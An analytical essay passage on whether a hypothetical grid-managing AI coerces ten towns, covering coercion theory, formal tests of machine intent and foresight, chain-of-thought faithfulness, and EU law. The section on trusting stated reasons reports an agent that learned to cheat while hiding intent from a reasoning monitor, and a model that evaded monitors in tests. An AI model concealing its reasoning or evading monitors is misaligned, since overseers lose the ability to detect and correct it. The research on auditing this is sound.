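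Valentini and Wollner's disagreement about the dismissed worker is mainly over the word "coercion". Both think she may be entitled to a justification. If the same is true of the towns, a drafter can protect them without deciding whether the AI coerced them.

Calling the purchase coercive can still have practical consequences, because coercion in the ordinary sense may invalidate consent. Suppose the towns sign contracts to join the grid after the AI's purchase. If the purchase coerced them in that sense, they might be able to cancel the contracts, even though the grid's operator had done nothing wrong. On Valentini's definition, calling the purchase coercive implies only that someone must justify it. A rule that used her definition but attached the ordinary consequences would be too harsh, like a law that let dismissed employees cancel the contracts they signed with their next employers.

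Hale also noticed that calling conduct coercive can determine who has to make a case, because people demand a special justification for coercive conduct but not for other conduct. If the AI's purchase counts as coercive, its operator has to explain why it was necessary; otherwise, the towns may first have to show that someone wronged them.

A related criticism is that the concept of coercion may be unnecessary. Nicole Hassoun argues that global institutions coerce almost everyone, and that this is legitimate only if people are autonomous enough to consent, which requires food and water. In *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion*, Tan (2014) replies that if autonomy is so important, it already gives us a reason to provide food and water, whether or not anyone coerces the people who lack them.

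Tan finds Valentini's broad notion of coercion illuminating and does not make this objection to it, but one could adapt the objection to ask why we shouldn't protect people's freedom directly, if that is what matters. A possible answer is that her definition also identifies who has to explain the loss. A town may lose its affordable supply because a mine floods, a government raises taxes or an AI buys batteries. The loss may be equally bad each time, but when a mine floods there may be nobody to ask for a justification.

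Valentini's definition is therefore a test for when someone owes an explanation. If a drafter turned it into a prohibition, it would also forbid conduct that she considers justified, such as dismissals that save a company.

### The large and the small purchase

Valentini would treat the first two versions of the large purchase alike, because the effect is foreseeable whether the AI buys the extra batteries to make the towns join or merely predicts that they will. The purchase is then coercive if it is avoidable and the loss to the towns is not trivial. The loss is arguably not trivial, since the purchase nearly doubles the cost of local supply.

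The smaller purchase might also count under Valentini's account. It is not unintended pressure, because it changes no town's choice, but Valentini does not require that anyone choose differently. According to Wollner's summary of her later book, an agent can restrict people's freedom by making their options fewer or worse, or by making those options depend more on what others do. The smaller purchase reduces the price advantage of local supply over joining from 30 to 10, so a much smaller further purchase would be enough to change the towns' choice.

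As Valentini appears to understand avoidability, the pressure from the large purchase is avoidable simply because the AI could have refrained from buying, even if no smaller purchase had been possible.

A defender of the AI might propose a stricter test, on which pressure is avoidable only if the AI could have done its job without it. Whether the pressure was avoidable then depends on how one describes the job. The smaller purchase reduces the yearly risk of failure to 0.3%, which is enough if the AI has to keep the risk below 0.5%, but not if it has to make the risk as low as possible, because the large purchase reduces it to 0.2%.

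If the AI is allowed to pay the towns, it might have other ways to meet even the more demanding goal. If the extra batteries reduce the risk by themselves, it could buy them and also pay for the subsidy described earlier, which restores the towns' original choice. If the risk falls only when the towns join, it could make the smaller purchase and pay each town 11 a year to join. Joining would then cost each town 119, against 120 for local supply, so all ten would join. This would cost 110 a year and save 1,000.

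Valentini's reading is better for a drafter. Under the stricter test, an operator could excuse more pressure by giving its AI a more ambitious goal. If the lack of alternatives counts as a justification instead, the operator has to show that it looked for alternatives and that the goal was worth the loss to the towns. The drawback is that avoidability then excludes little beyond accidents, such as a supplier delivering ten times as many batteries as the AI ordered, because almost anything the AI chooses to do is avoidable. For an AI that foresees nearly everything, only the requirement that the loss not be trivial would exclude much.

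On Hale's view, neither the AI's aims nor its predictions matter. The towns pay for batteries or electricity to escape something worse, and they did so before the guardian AI existed. The AI's purchases only change how much power the sellers have over the towns.

| Situation | Valentini | Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchase, AI wants the towns to join | Coercion if the loss is not trivial | Coercion |
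| Large purchase, AI foresees that they will join | Coercion if the loss is not trivial | Coercion |
| Large purchase, AI does not model the towns | Coercion if the loss is also reasonably foreseeable | Coercion |
| Smaller purchase | Coercion only if paying 20 more is not trivial | Coercion |
| No guardian AI | No coercion by the AI | Coercion by whoever sells to the towns |

The person who locked out her flatmate was reasonably ignorant, which weakens any comparison the operator might draw between her and an AI that does not model the towns. Anyone who buys enough batteries to nearly double other people's costs can expect to affect them, and could find out who they are. If the AI can't do this, the people who built or deployed it probably can. A developer who built an AI that ignores the towns could therefore escape a foresight clause, but not Valentini's test. If the towns had kept their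 use of batteries secret, the comparison would be fairer, and Valentini would probably find no coercion.

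## Finding out what an AI system intended and foresaw

The guardian AI's invoices look the same whether it bought the extra batteries to make ten towns join the grid or because the batteries themselves make the grid safer. An intent clause forbids the purchase only in the first case, so whoever applies the clause needs a test for the AI's reasons. Applying a foresight clause requires a test for the AI's predictions. Researchers have produced exact definitions of intention that fit machines, but they are hard to apply to a system whose beliefs and goals nobody can inspect directly.

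### What the AI stands to gain

An investigation can start with the AI's objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an AI's situation as a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the AI's decision, a node for its utility (whatever it tries to maximise), and nodes for other variables, such as prices. Arrows show which nodes affect which.

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a way for it to gain utility. To check this, keep everything else as it is under the AI's best policy and change only X, to the value it would have had if the AI had made some other decision, d. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

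E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where E[U] is the expected utility of that policy.

The guardian AI's objective is to reduce the expected loss from grid failures, which is 2,000 a year after the large purchase. Suppose the AI keeps its batteries but the towns stay local, as they would have after the small purchase. If the towns' joining makes the grid safer, the expected loss rises to 3,000, so the AI has an incentive to control their choice. If the extra batteries make the grid safer by themselves, the loss stays at 2,000 and the AI has no such incentive.

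The diagram alone is often enough to tell whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows one if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

| What makes the grid safer | Paths from the purchase |
|---|---|
| The towns' joining | purchase → price of local supply → towns join → risk of failure |
| The extra batteries | purchase → risk of failure; purchase → price of local supply → towns join |

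When the extra batteries do the work, the path through the towns leads nowhere that matters to the AI.

A designer can sometimes remove a system's incentive to change people's opinions by removing the causal path from those changes to its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a system that recommends posts earns reward for clicks, so it can earn more by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. If it instead earns reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, changing their opinions doesn't increase its reward. Later work on path-specific objectives develops this idea.

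The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same if having the towns join saved 1 a year instead of 1,000. Whoever draws it also has to know what causes what.

An incentive is different from an intention. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward in training. The system may still never do it, perhaps because it had too little data or training. They say a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.

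Suppose the grid would be safer if the towns joined it, but the guardian AI never learned that expensive batteries drive towns to join. It makes the large battery purchase because it learned in training to buy whenever a supplier offers a discount. The AI has an incentive to pressure the towns and does pressure them, but it does not intend to.

The diagram is more useful for ruling an intention out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. If no such path runs through the towns, the AI did not intend them to join, provided the diagram correctly describes the AI's own beliefs and goals. A diagram of the objective its designers wrote down may not describe them correctly, because a trained system can end up pursuing a different goal.

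### Holding the towns' choice fixed

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if she would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues test for this by asking whether some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

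In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could have the insurance money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

Let a be the action the agent chose, a′ an alternative and O the outcome in question. The agent intends O if

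U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O as it would be under a),

where U is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. For the guardian AI, O is the towns' joining, and a higher utility means a lower expected loss.

| What makes the grid safer | Loss after large purchase | Loss after small purchase | Loss after small purchase if the towns are certain to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The towns' joining | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
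| The extra batteries | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If the towns' joining is what makes the grid safer, the AI has no reason to make the large purchase once they are certain to join, so it intended them to join. If the extra batteries are what make the grid safer, the large purchase still saves 1,000 when the towns are certain to join, so their joining is only a side effect. An AI that does not model the towns has no beliefs about their joining to hold fixed, so it cannot have intended them to join.

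The test also covers effects intended as means. If local supply were certain to cost 190 even after the small purchase, the towns would join and the AI would not need the extra batteries. An AI that wants the towns to join therefore also intends the price rise, as a means to that end.

This simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose half of the safety gain comes from the extra batteries and half from the towns' joining, and the AI takes into account the extra batteries' price of 300 a year. The total cost of the large purchase, including the expected loss, is then 2,300. If the towns were certain to join anyway, the total for the small purchase would be 2,500, so the AI would still prefer the large one. Under the test, joining would count as a side effect, even though the AI treated it as a reason for the purchase.

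Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty with Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and would have planted it to kill either one alone. Both papers solve this by holding several outcomes fixed together and looking for a set that removes the agent's reason to act only if every outcome in it is included. If the small purchase came with both halves of the safety gain, it would cost the AI 2,000, which is better than 2,300. Neither half is enough alone, so the AI intended both. Real side effects stay out of the set because holding them fixed makes no difference.

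What an agent intended can also depend on which alternative its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with taking the other job, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, but compared with not working, he also intended to earn the money. For the guardian AI, the small purchase is the natural comparison, because the dispute is about the extra batteries.

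Ward and colleagues point out a flaw in the earlier definition, which can count an agent as intending a result that it knows it cannot influence. Their definition requires the agent to believe that its action affects whether the result occurs. If the AI knew that one town would join anyway because its generator had burned down, it intentionally caused only the other nine to join.

Both definitions are narrower than some legal ideas of intent. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance does not need the passengers to die, so by this test he does not intend their deaths. Ward and colleagues list Hal Ashton's proposed requirements for defining intent in algorithms, and under one of these the man indirectly intends to kill the passengers, because intent includes side effects that are almost certain. An AI that bought the batteries for their own sake, but was almost sure that the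 towns would join, would then indirectly intend them to join. A clause that uses only the word "intend" could be read in either sense.

### The closeness problem

A formal test can give different answers for the same act depending on how people describe it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. The trolley will stop if it hits a man on the side track. Whoever pulls the lever seems to be using the man's death to save the five.

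Suppose the model has one variable for whether the trolley hits the man and another for whether he dies. The agent intended the trolley to hit him, because only the collision stops it. But she did not intend to kill him, because she would still have to pull the lever to save the five even if he were certain to die anyway. If the model instead has a single variable, his death, and his death stops the trolley, then she did intend to kill him. The closeness problem is that one can describe an intention so finely that it no longer includes the harm.

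The operator of the guardian AI could use the same method. Suppose the AI raises the price of local supply to make the towns join. In a coarse model, the towns join because they lose their affordable supply. If that loss were guaranteed even with the small purchase, the towns would join and the AI would not need the large purchase, so by this model it intended the loss. A finer model adds a variable for the price, which separately causes the towns to join and to lose their affordable supply. Guaranteeing only the loss would not make any town join, so the AI would still prefer the large purchase. By this model, it intended the price of 190 but not the loss of affordable supply.

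Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable for hitting the man and killing him suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. That makes sense for people, but it would favour sophisticated AI systems, because an AI that distinguishes the effects of its actions more finely would count as intending fewer harms.

Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI's concepts may differ from people's, so that its planning does not look like planning to influence anyone. The guardian AI, for example, might have a variable for the demand connected to the grid but none for towns. Increasing that demand would mean getting the towns to join, but an investigator would have to establish that connection. Carroll and colleagues think it could be impossible to translate reliably between such different sets of concepts.

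*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticises models of the trolley problem that treat a death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, and recommends modelling how the lever moves the trolley instead. For the grid, this would mean including the price and the towns' response instead of treating "the towns join" as a direct effect of buying batteries. A detailed model makes the causal steps clearer, but it also gives the operator more variables to use in separating the aim from the harm.

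Another test is based on who is involved instead of which outcome the agent wants. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), one effect is a mere side effect of achieving another if we could remove the people and things involved in the first and still achieve the second. The harm to the man on the loop fails this test because the trolley would not stop without him. The harm to the towns also fails if the safety gain depends on their joining, because the extra batteries would not make the grid safer without them. The result is the same however finely we describe the harm, because removing the towns removes both the demand they add and the choice they lose.

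But the removal test can wrongly class a side effect as a means. Suppose the extra batteries make the grid safer by themselves, but the only warehouse that can hold them belongs to one of the towns. Without the towns there would be no warehouse and no safety gain, so the test would class the pressure on the towns as a means. The paper describes its definition as imperfect. A drafter can instead limit the closeness problem by naming the protected variable in the clause, such as the cost of a town's local supply.

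### Testing a system's behaviour

Since investigators usually can't read an AI's beliefs and goals, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, in which investigators make the outcome certain and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that this version agrees with their original definition if the system chooses optimally in every altered situation and, when two policies are equally good, switches to the alternative.

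Investigators could run a copy of the guardian AI in a simulation where all ten towns have already signed contracts to join. If it switches to the small purchase, getting them to join was part of its reason for the large one. But if batteries cost the AI nothing, the two purchases are equally good in the simulation, and it may still make the large one even though it did intend the towns to join. The simulation should therefore give each battery a small cost.

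The method can reveal that a system has learned a different goal from the one its designers wanted. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored it and ran to the end as before. By the behavioural test, the agent did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

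Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer partly to get him to seek help.

In another trial, the model was instructed to make a user say "banana", so it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if he had mentioned an apple. When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as one would expect if it intended the first word as a means to the second.

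In the last trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive. In either case, the added sentence did more than hold an outcome fixed.

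These demonstrations used an old model and don't show how often the test goes wrong. A similar problem could affect the grid simulation. If investigators tell the AI that the towns have signed contracts, they also draw its attention to the towns, which may change what it cares about as well as what it assumes.

A full test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, to cover cases like the one in which the AI had two sufficient reasons. If investigators treat each town's choice as a separate outcome, ten towns give 1,023 combinations. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every combination is infeasible.

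### What the AI predicted, could have predicted and should have predicted

Foresight seems easier to establish than intention, because a prediction may be on record. If the guardian AI logged a 90% probability that all ten towns would join, a foresight clause applies. But a missing forecast can mean that the AI did not know about the towns, that it knew but did not record a forecast, or that it could have worked out the answer but never tried.

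To distinguish these cases, investigators could restore a copy of the AI as it was before the purchase and ask what the purchase would do to electricity costs nearby. If the copy answers at once that the towns will probably join, the AI had enough information to predict the pressure, but this does not show that it did. As with the explosive, a question can prompt the AI to make a connection it had not made before. Investigators would do better to start with a broad question, such as whom the purchase would affect, and mention the towns only later. If the copy brings up the towns unprompted, that is stronger evidence that the AI had considered them.

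A clause that covers what the AI would have predicted if asked prevents one kind of evasion. A developer could give an AI a very good forecasting program but design it never to consult the program about bystanders. The AI would then not predict any pressure on them, though it easily could have.

If the AI really cannot model the towns, one can only ask what it should have predicted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss two people whose sincere beliefs do not excuse them. A driver who has had several beers thinks an accident is unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning about patients with heart conditions prescribes the drug, thinking it is harmless. They would judge how much the doctor is to blame by the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read the warning.

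They measure blame partly by how much more likely an action made the outcome than an alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly for the agent. Suppose the guardian AI thought the towns had a 5% chance of joining after the large purchase and no chance after the small one. The difference is 0.05. If a competent buyer would have put the chance after the large purchase at 90%, the difference is 0.9. The definition works with either probability, so someone still has to decide what the AI ought to have known. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two legal scholars, favour objective standards of this kind for AI.

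Whether the AI intended the towns to join depends on what it actually believed, because nobody acts for a reason they don't have. A judge needs an outside standard, rather than the AI's own beliefs, only to decide what the AI should have foreseen.

If ten copies of the guardian AI share the large purchase, each can correctly predict that the towns will join whether or not it buys its share. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each fisherman has a low degree of blame, although together they could have saved the fish stocks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the group as a single agent but leave open how to divide the blame among its members. A foresight clause should therefore cover what the AI predicted that all the copies would cause together.

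### How far to trust an AI's stated reasons

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the guardian AI worked this way, investigators could look there for a sentence about getting the towns to join. Finding one would be strong evidence of intent, since an AI has little to gain by inventing a forbidden motive. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the AI had no such intent.

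Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it relies on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises such studies. Reasoning models are more faithful than others, but in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the share of cases in which they admitted relying on a hint was often below 20%.

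If this figure applied to the guardian AI, its silence about a motive would be only weak evidence that it had none. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it 50% likely that the AI intended the towns to join, and assumes that it would mention this motive 20% of the time if it had it and never if it did not. If its reasoning doesn't mention the motive, she should lower her estimate only to 44%. The 20% figure comes from hints in test questions, so the true rate for motives for buying batteries could be quite different.

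Other researchers have cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not depend on what it wrote. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work, which suggests that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. It also describes research that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect what matters from the reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. For example, the guardian AI might truthfully write that extra batteries steady the grid but omit that it was also counting on the towns to join.

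Training can make a model's stated reasons a worse guide to its intent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that developers reward models for giving reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, so it should be no surprise if models become good at producing such reasons, whatever happened inside them. It cites an experiment in which a second model watched an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much pressure from training, the agent learned to cheat while hiding its intent. A developer who penalised the guardian AI for writing about pressure on the towns might likewise stop it from writing such sentences without changing its motive.

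OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it evaded the company's monitors. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

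Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

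Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worry more about later models, because they fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A clause that relied on an AI's written reasoning could become unenforceable if the developer replaced that AI with a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

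### How people judge side effects

Even with good evidence about the AI, someone has to decide how to interpret it. Human judges have a bias in doing this, which Knobe (2003) discovered using two short stories in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. In one, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment.

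The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories. Yet when Knobe asked people about them, 82% of those who read about the harm thought that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit thought that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with another pair of stories, and a large body of later research supports the general pattern.

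Researchers disagree about why this happens. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. That concept may be partly moral, or people may call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. The details of the story could matter too, since he hears a warning and dismisses it. Knobe cautioned that ordinary language does not settle what is really intentional.

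Suppose the guardian AI buys the extra batteries because they make the grid safer and predicts that the towns will have to join. If judges respond as Knobe's readers did, most will call the pressure intentional and find that the AI broke an intent clause, even though it would have bought the same batteries if the towns had already joined.

The counterfactual test helps because a judge can apply it without using the word "intentionally", by asking what the AI would have bought if the towns had been certain to join. She can also imagine that the same purchase had made local supply cheaper, perhaps because the battery factory expanded to meet the order, and ask whether she would say the AI had lowered the towns' bills intentionally. If her answer changes only because the effect is welcome, she is judging the effect rather than the AI's reasons.

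## What existing laws and AI developers' rules forbid

Legislators have also had to choose whether to base rules on aim, knowledge or effect, usually with states, companies or employers in mind. Few of their rules would apply directly to the guardian AI, but a drafter can borrow their wording, though each wording leaves different cases uncovered.

### "In order to"

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), allows it to retaliate when another country uses trade or investment pressure to influence European policy. Under Article 2, a country engages in economic coercion if it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment "in order to" prevent or obtain a particular act by the EU or a member state, and thereby interferes in a legitimate sovereign choice.

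This definition avoids some of the philosophers' disputes. It covers both preventing an act and compelling one, so it doesn't depend on whether Miller was right to separate them. It also covers measures that fail and measures that a country imposes without first threatening them. Nozick would not call either one coercion.

But the definition of economic coercion does require an aim. Suppose a country restricts lithium exports because its own factories are running short, and lithium becomes so expensive in Europe that one member state abandons a plan to subsidise battery factories. This is not economic coercion, even if the government restricting exports predicted it. It would be if that government had imposed the restriction to make the state drop the subsidy. The aim must also concern a particular act. A government that only wanted to weaken Europe's battery industry, and didn't care what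 anyone in Europe did about it, would probably fall outside the definition too.

Governments seldom admit to coercion, so Article 2 requires the Commission and the Council to consider how severe, broad and long-lasting the measure is, whether the country has a pattern of such interference, whether it is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. A pattern of interference is evidence of an aim. A legitimate concern suggests another reason for the measure, but it also looks like a justification. Valentini would first ask whether there was coercion and then whether anyone could justify it, whereas under Article 2 a good enough reason may mean that there was no coercion.

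Normally, the Commission has up to four months to examine a measure, and the Council then has up to ten weeks to decide. The EU can impose countermeasures only if talks fail, and the countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU. An intent test is workable in this procedure because a government that wants something from the EU must eventually make that known. The guardian AI, however, can influence what the towns do through prices without ever telling them what it wants.

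### The ban on intervention between states

International law has a much older rule against interference. A state may not use coercion to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the US had broken this rule by funding, arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. Nicaragua also complained that the US had suspended aid, cut its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. The court found that these measures did not break the rule, but did not explain why.

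The court also did not require proof that the US, like the contras, wanted to overthrow the government. A state can intend to coerce without sharing the final aims of the people it pays to do it.

States still disagree about what coercion involves. Denmark holds that neither treaties nor customary law define the term, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's summary. Germany holds that a state violates the ban on intervention only if it intends to intervene, because the ban would otherwise be too broad. New Zealand also requires intent but would sometimes infer it from the effects. Many governments have published their views on the ban without taking a position on whether intent is required.

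Whether intervention requires intent matters when a state interferes in another's affairs without demanding anything. Suppose a state hides malware in a rival's military network, and the malware spreads to the election commission's computers and disrupts a vote. If intent is required, that state has not intervened in the election. The question hardly matters when a state backs a demand with a threat, since nobody does that by accident.

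Opponents of the intent requirement point out that the victim's loss is the same either way, and that an attacker can always claim the damage was an accident. Supporters can answer that if smoke from one country forces its neighbour to spend heavily on protecting its people, the neighbour has changed its policy because of what the first country did, but "coercion" seems the wrong word. The neighbour may still have other legal remedies. Similarly, the malware may have violated the rival's sovereignty even if it was not intervention.

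This last argument works for states but doesn't carry over easily to AI. States can accept a narrow ban on coercion because other rules cover careless damage. If the non-interference clause is the towns' only protection against the guardian AI, requiring intent leaves them unprotected whenever the AI pressures them without meaning to.

### "The objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act can prohibit an AI system that distorts people's behaviour even when that isn't the objective, but only if the system uses certain techniques. Article 5 of the Act has banned certain AI practices outright since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion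 must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), an intent to distort behaviour is enough for the ban to apply but isn't required. The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the company that provides the system, whoever uses it or the system itself. The Commission adds that a system can manipulate people without any human wanting it to, perhaps because it learned from data full of manipulation or because manipulative answers earned better ratings in training.

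One of its examples is a company's healthy-living chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise hard without rest or water. The ban applies if one could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, even if the company did not intend any harm.

This clause still depends on more than effects. Its description of the technique includes the word "purposefully", and the Commission does not count incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. It takes a similar view of chatbots that occasionally make things up. When assessing the likelihood of harm, the Commission considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. It does not count harm from outside factors that the company could neither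 control nor reasonably foresee. In practice, the test is close to negligence and to Valentini's definition, which depends on what someone could have foreseen and avoided.

None of this would help the towns. A council's new electricity bill leaves it with worse options, but it still understands them, and nobody has tampered with its judgement. Even if the guardian AI bought the batteries to make the towns join, it used no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, so Article 5(1)(a) would not prohibit the purchase. If the AI also falsely told residents that a permanent shortage had caused the price rise, that technique would count as deceptive, but an extra 30 a year for a whole town would hardly be significant harm.

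Article 5(1)(b) comes a little closer to covering this case. It requires no special technique and bans systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances, if the aim or the result is to change their behaviour substantially and in a harmful way. If the guardian AI chose this purchase because the towns' residents were too poor to pay 190, one could argue that it was exploiting their poverty. The Commission understands exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability, so the argument is much weaker if the AI wanted the batteries for their own sake, because it would have gained just as much if the neighbours had been rich.

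Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, and each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision and enforcement as highly fragmented and decentralised. A drafter who copies the words "or the effect" therefore cannot assume that every authority will read them as the Commission does.

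The Commission looks to consumer law for the meaning of "distortion", but competition law also distinguishes between an objective and an effect. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. If two battery dealers agree on a minimum price, the agreement restricts competition by object, and an authority does not have to show that anyone paid more. Courts take this approach because experience shows that such agreements nearly always do harm. If the dealers agree only to share a warehouse, the authority has to prove an effect by comparing the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

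Courts judge an agreement's "object" mainly from its terms and its economic and legal context. They may also consider what the companies wanted, but they do not have to. The distinction between object and effect therefore determines what an authority must prove about harm, not whether the companies meant to do harm or only foresaw it. Someone who borrowed "object or effect" for an AI clause to catch bad motives would be copying the wrong rule.

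Article 101 also applies only where companies have coordinated in some way. In Brown and MacKay's model, a firm's algorithm responds to its rival's prices so quickly that the rival gives up competing, but the firm has made no agreement with anyone. A separate article forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and the algorithm can work even if the firm isn't dominant. So a law that doesn't require intent can still fail to cover deliberate pressure, because of the form the pressure takes.

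### "Undue pressure"

The EU comes closest to an effects clause in its 2024 Platform Work Directive. The directive forbids delivery apps and other digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endangers their safety or health. The rule doesn't mention aims or predictions, so if European riders faced shrinking time limits like those in China, they would not have to show that a platform wanted them to run red lights, or even knew that they did.

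They would have to show that the pressure was undue, which is hard because every deadline puts some pressure on somebody. A judge could ask whether a careful rider who obeys the traffic laws can meet a delivery's time limit, and could test this by mapping the route and cycling it. No such test exists for the towns, because whether 190 puts undue pressure on them depends on what they ought to have to pay. Applying the word "undue" therefore requires the moral baseline that an effects clause seemed to avoid.

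The workers would also have to show that the software caused the pressure. In Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), some gig workers from outside the EU report that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work. The organisation also cites a study by the Technical University of Dresden, in which delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. The workers' accounts are evidence of pressure, but the accident figures alone can't show how much of the danger comes from the apps, since inexperience probably explains a good deal of it.

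The rule protects only "platform workers", which the directive defines as people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. It does not protect riders who are truly self-employed, or pedestrians hit by a rider. The directive's legal presumption that workers are employees when a platform directs and controls their work is therefore important. Human Rights Watch cites a European Commission estimate that roughly a fifth of the EU's platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* lists further rights, including information about automated systems and human review of significant decisions.

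A directive binds governments, and a private company generally has to follow it only once it is part of national law. The deadline for writing this directive into national law was 2 December 2026. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements.

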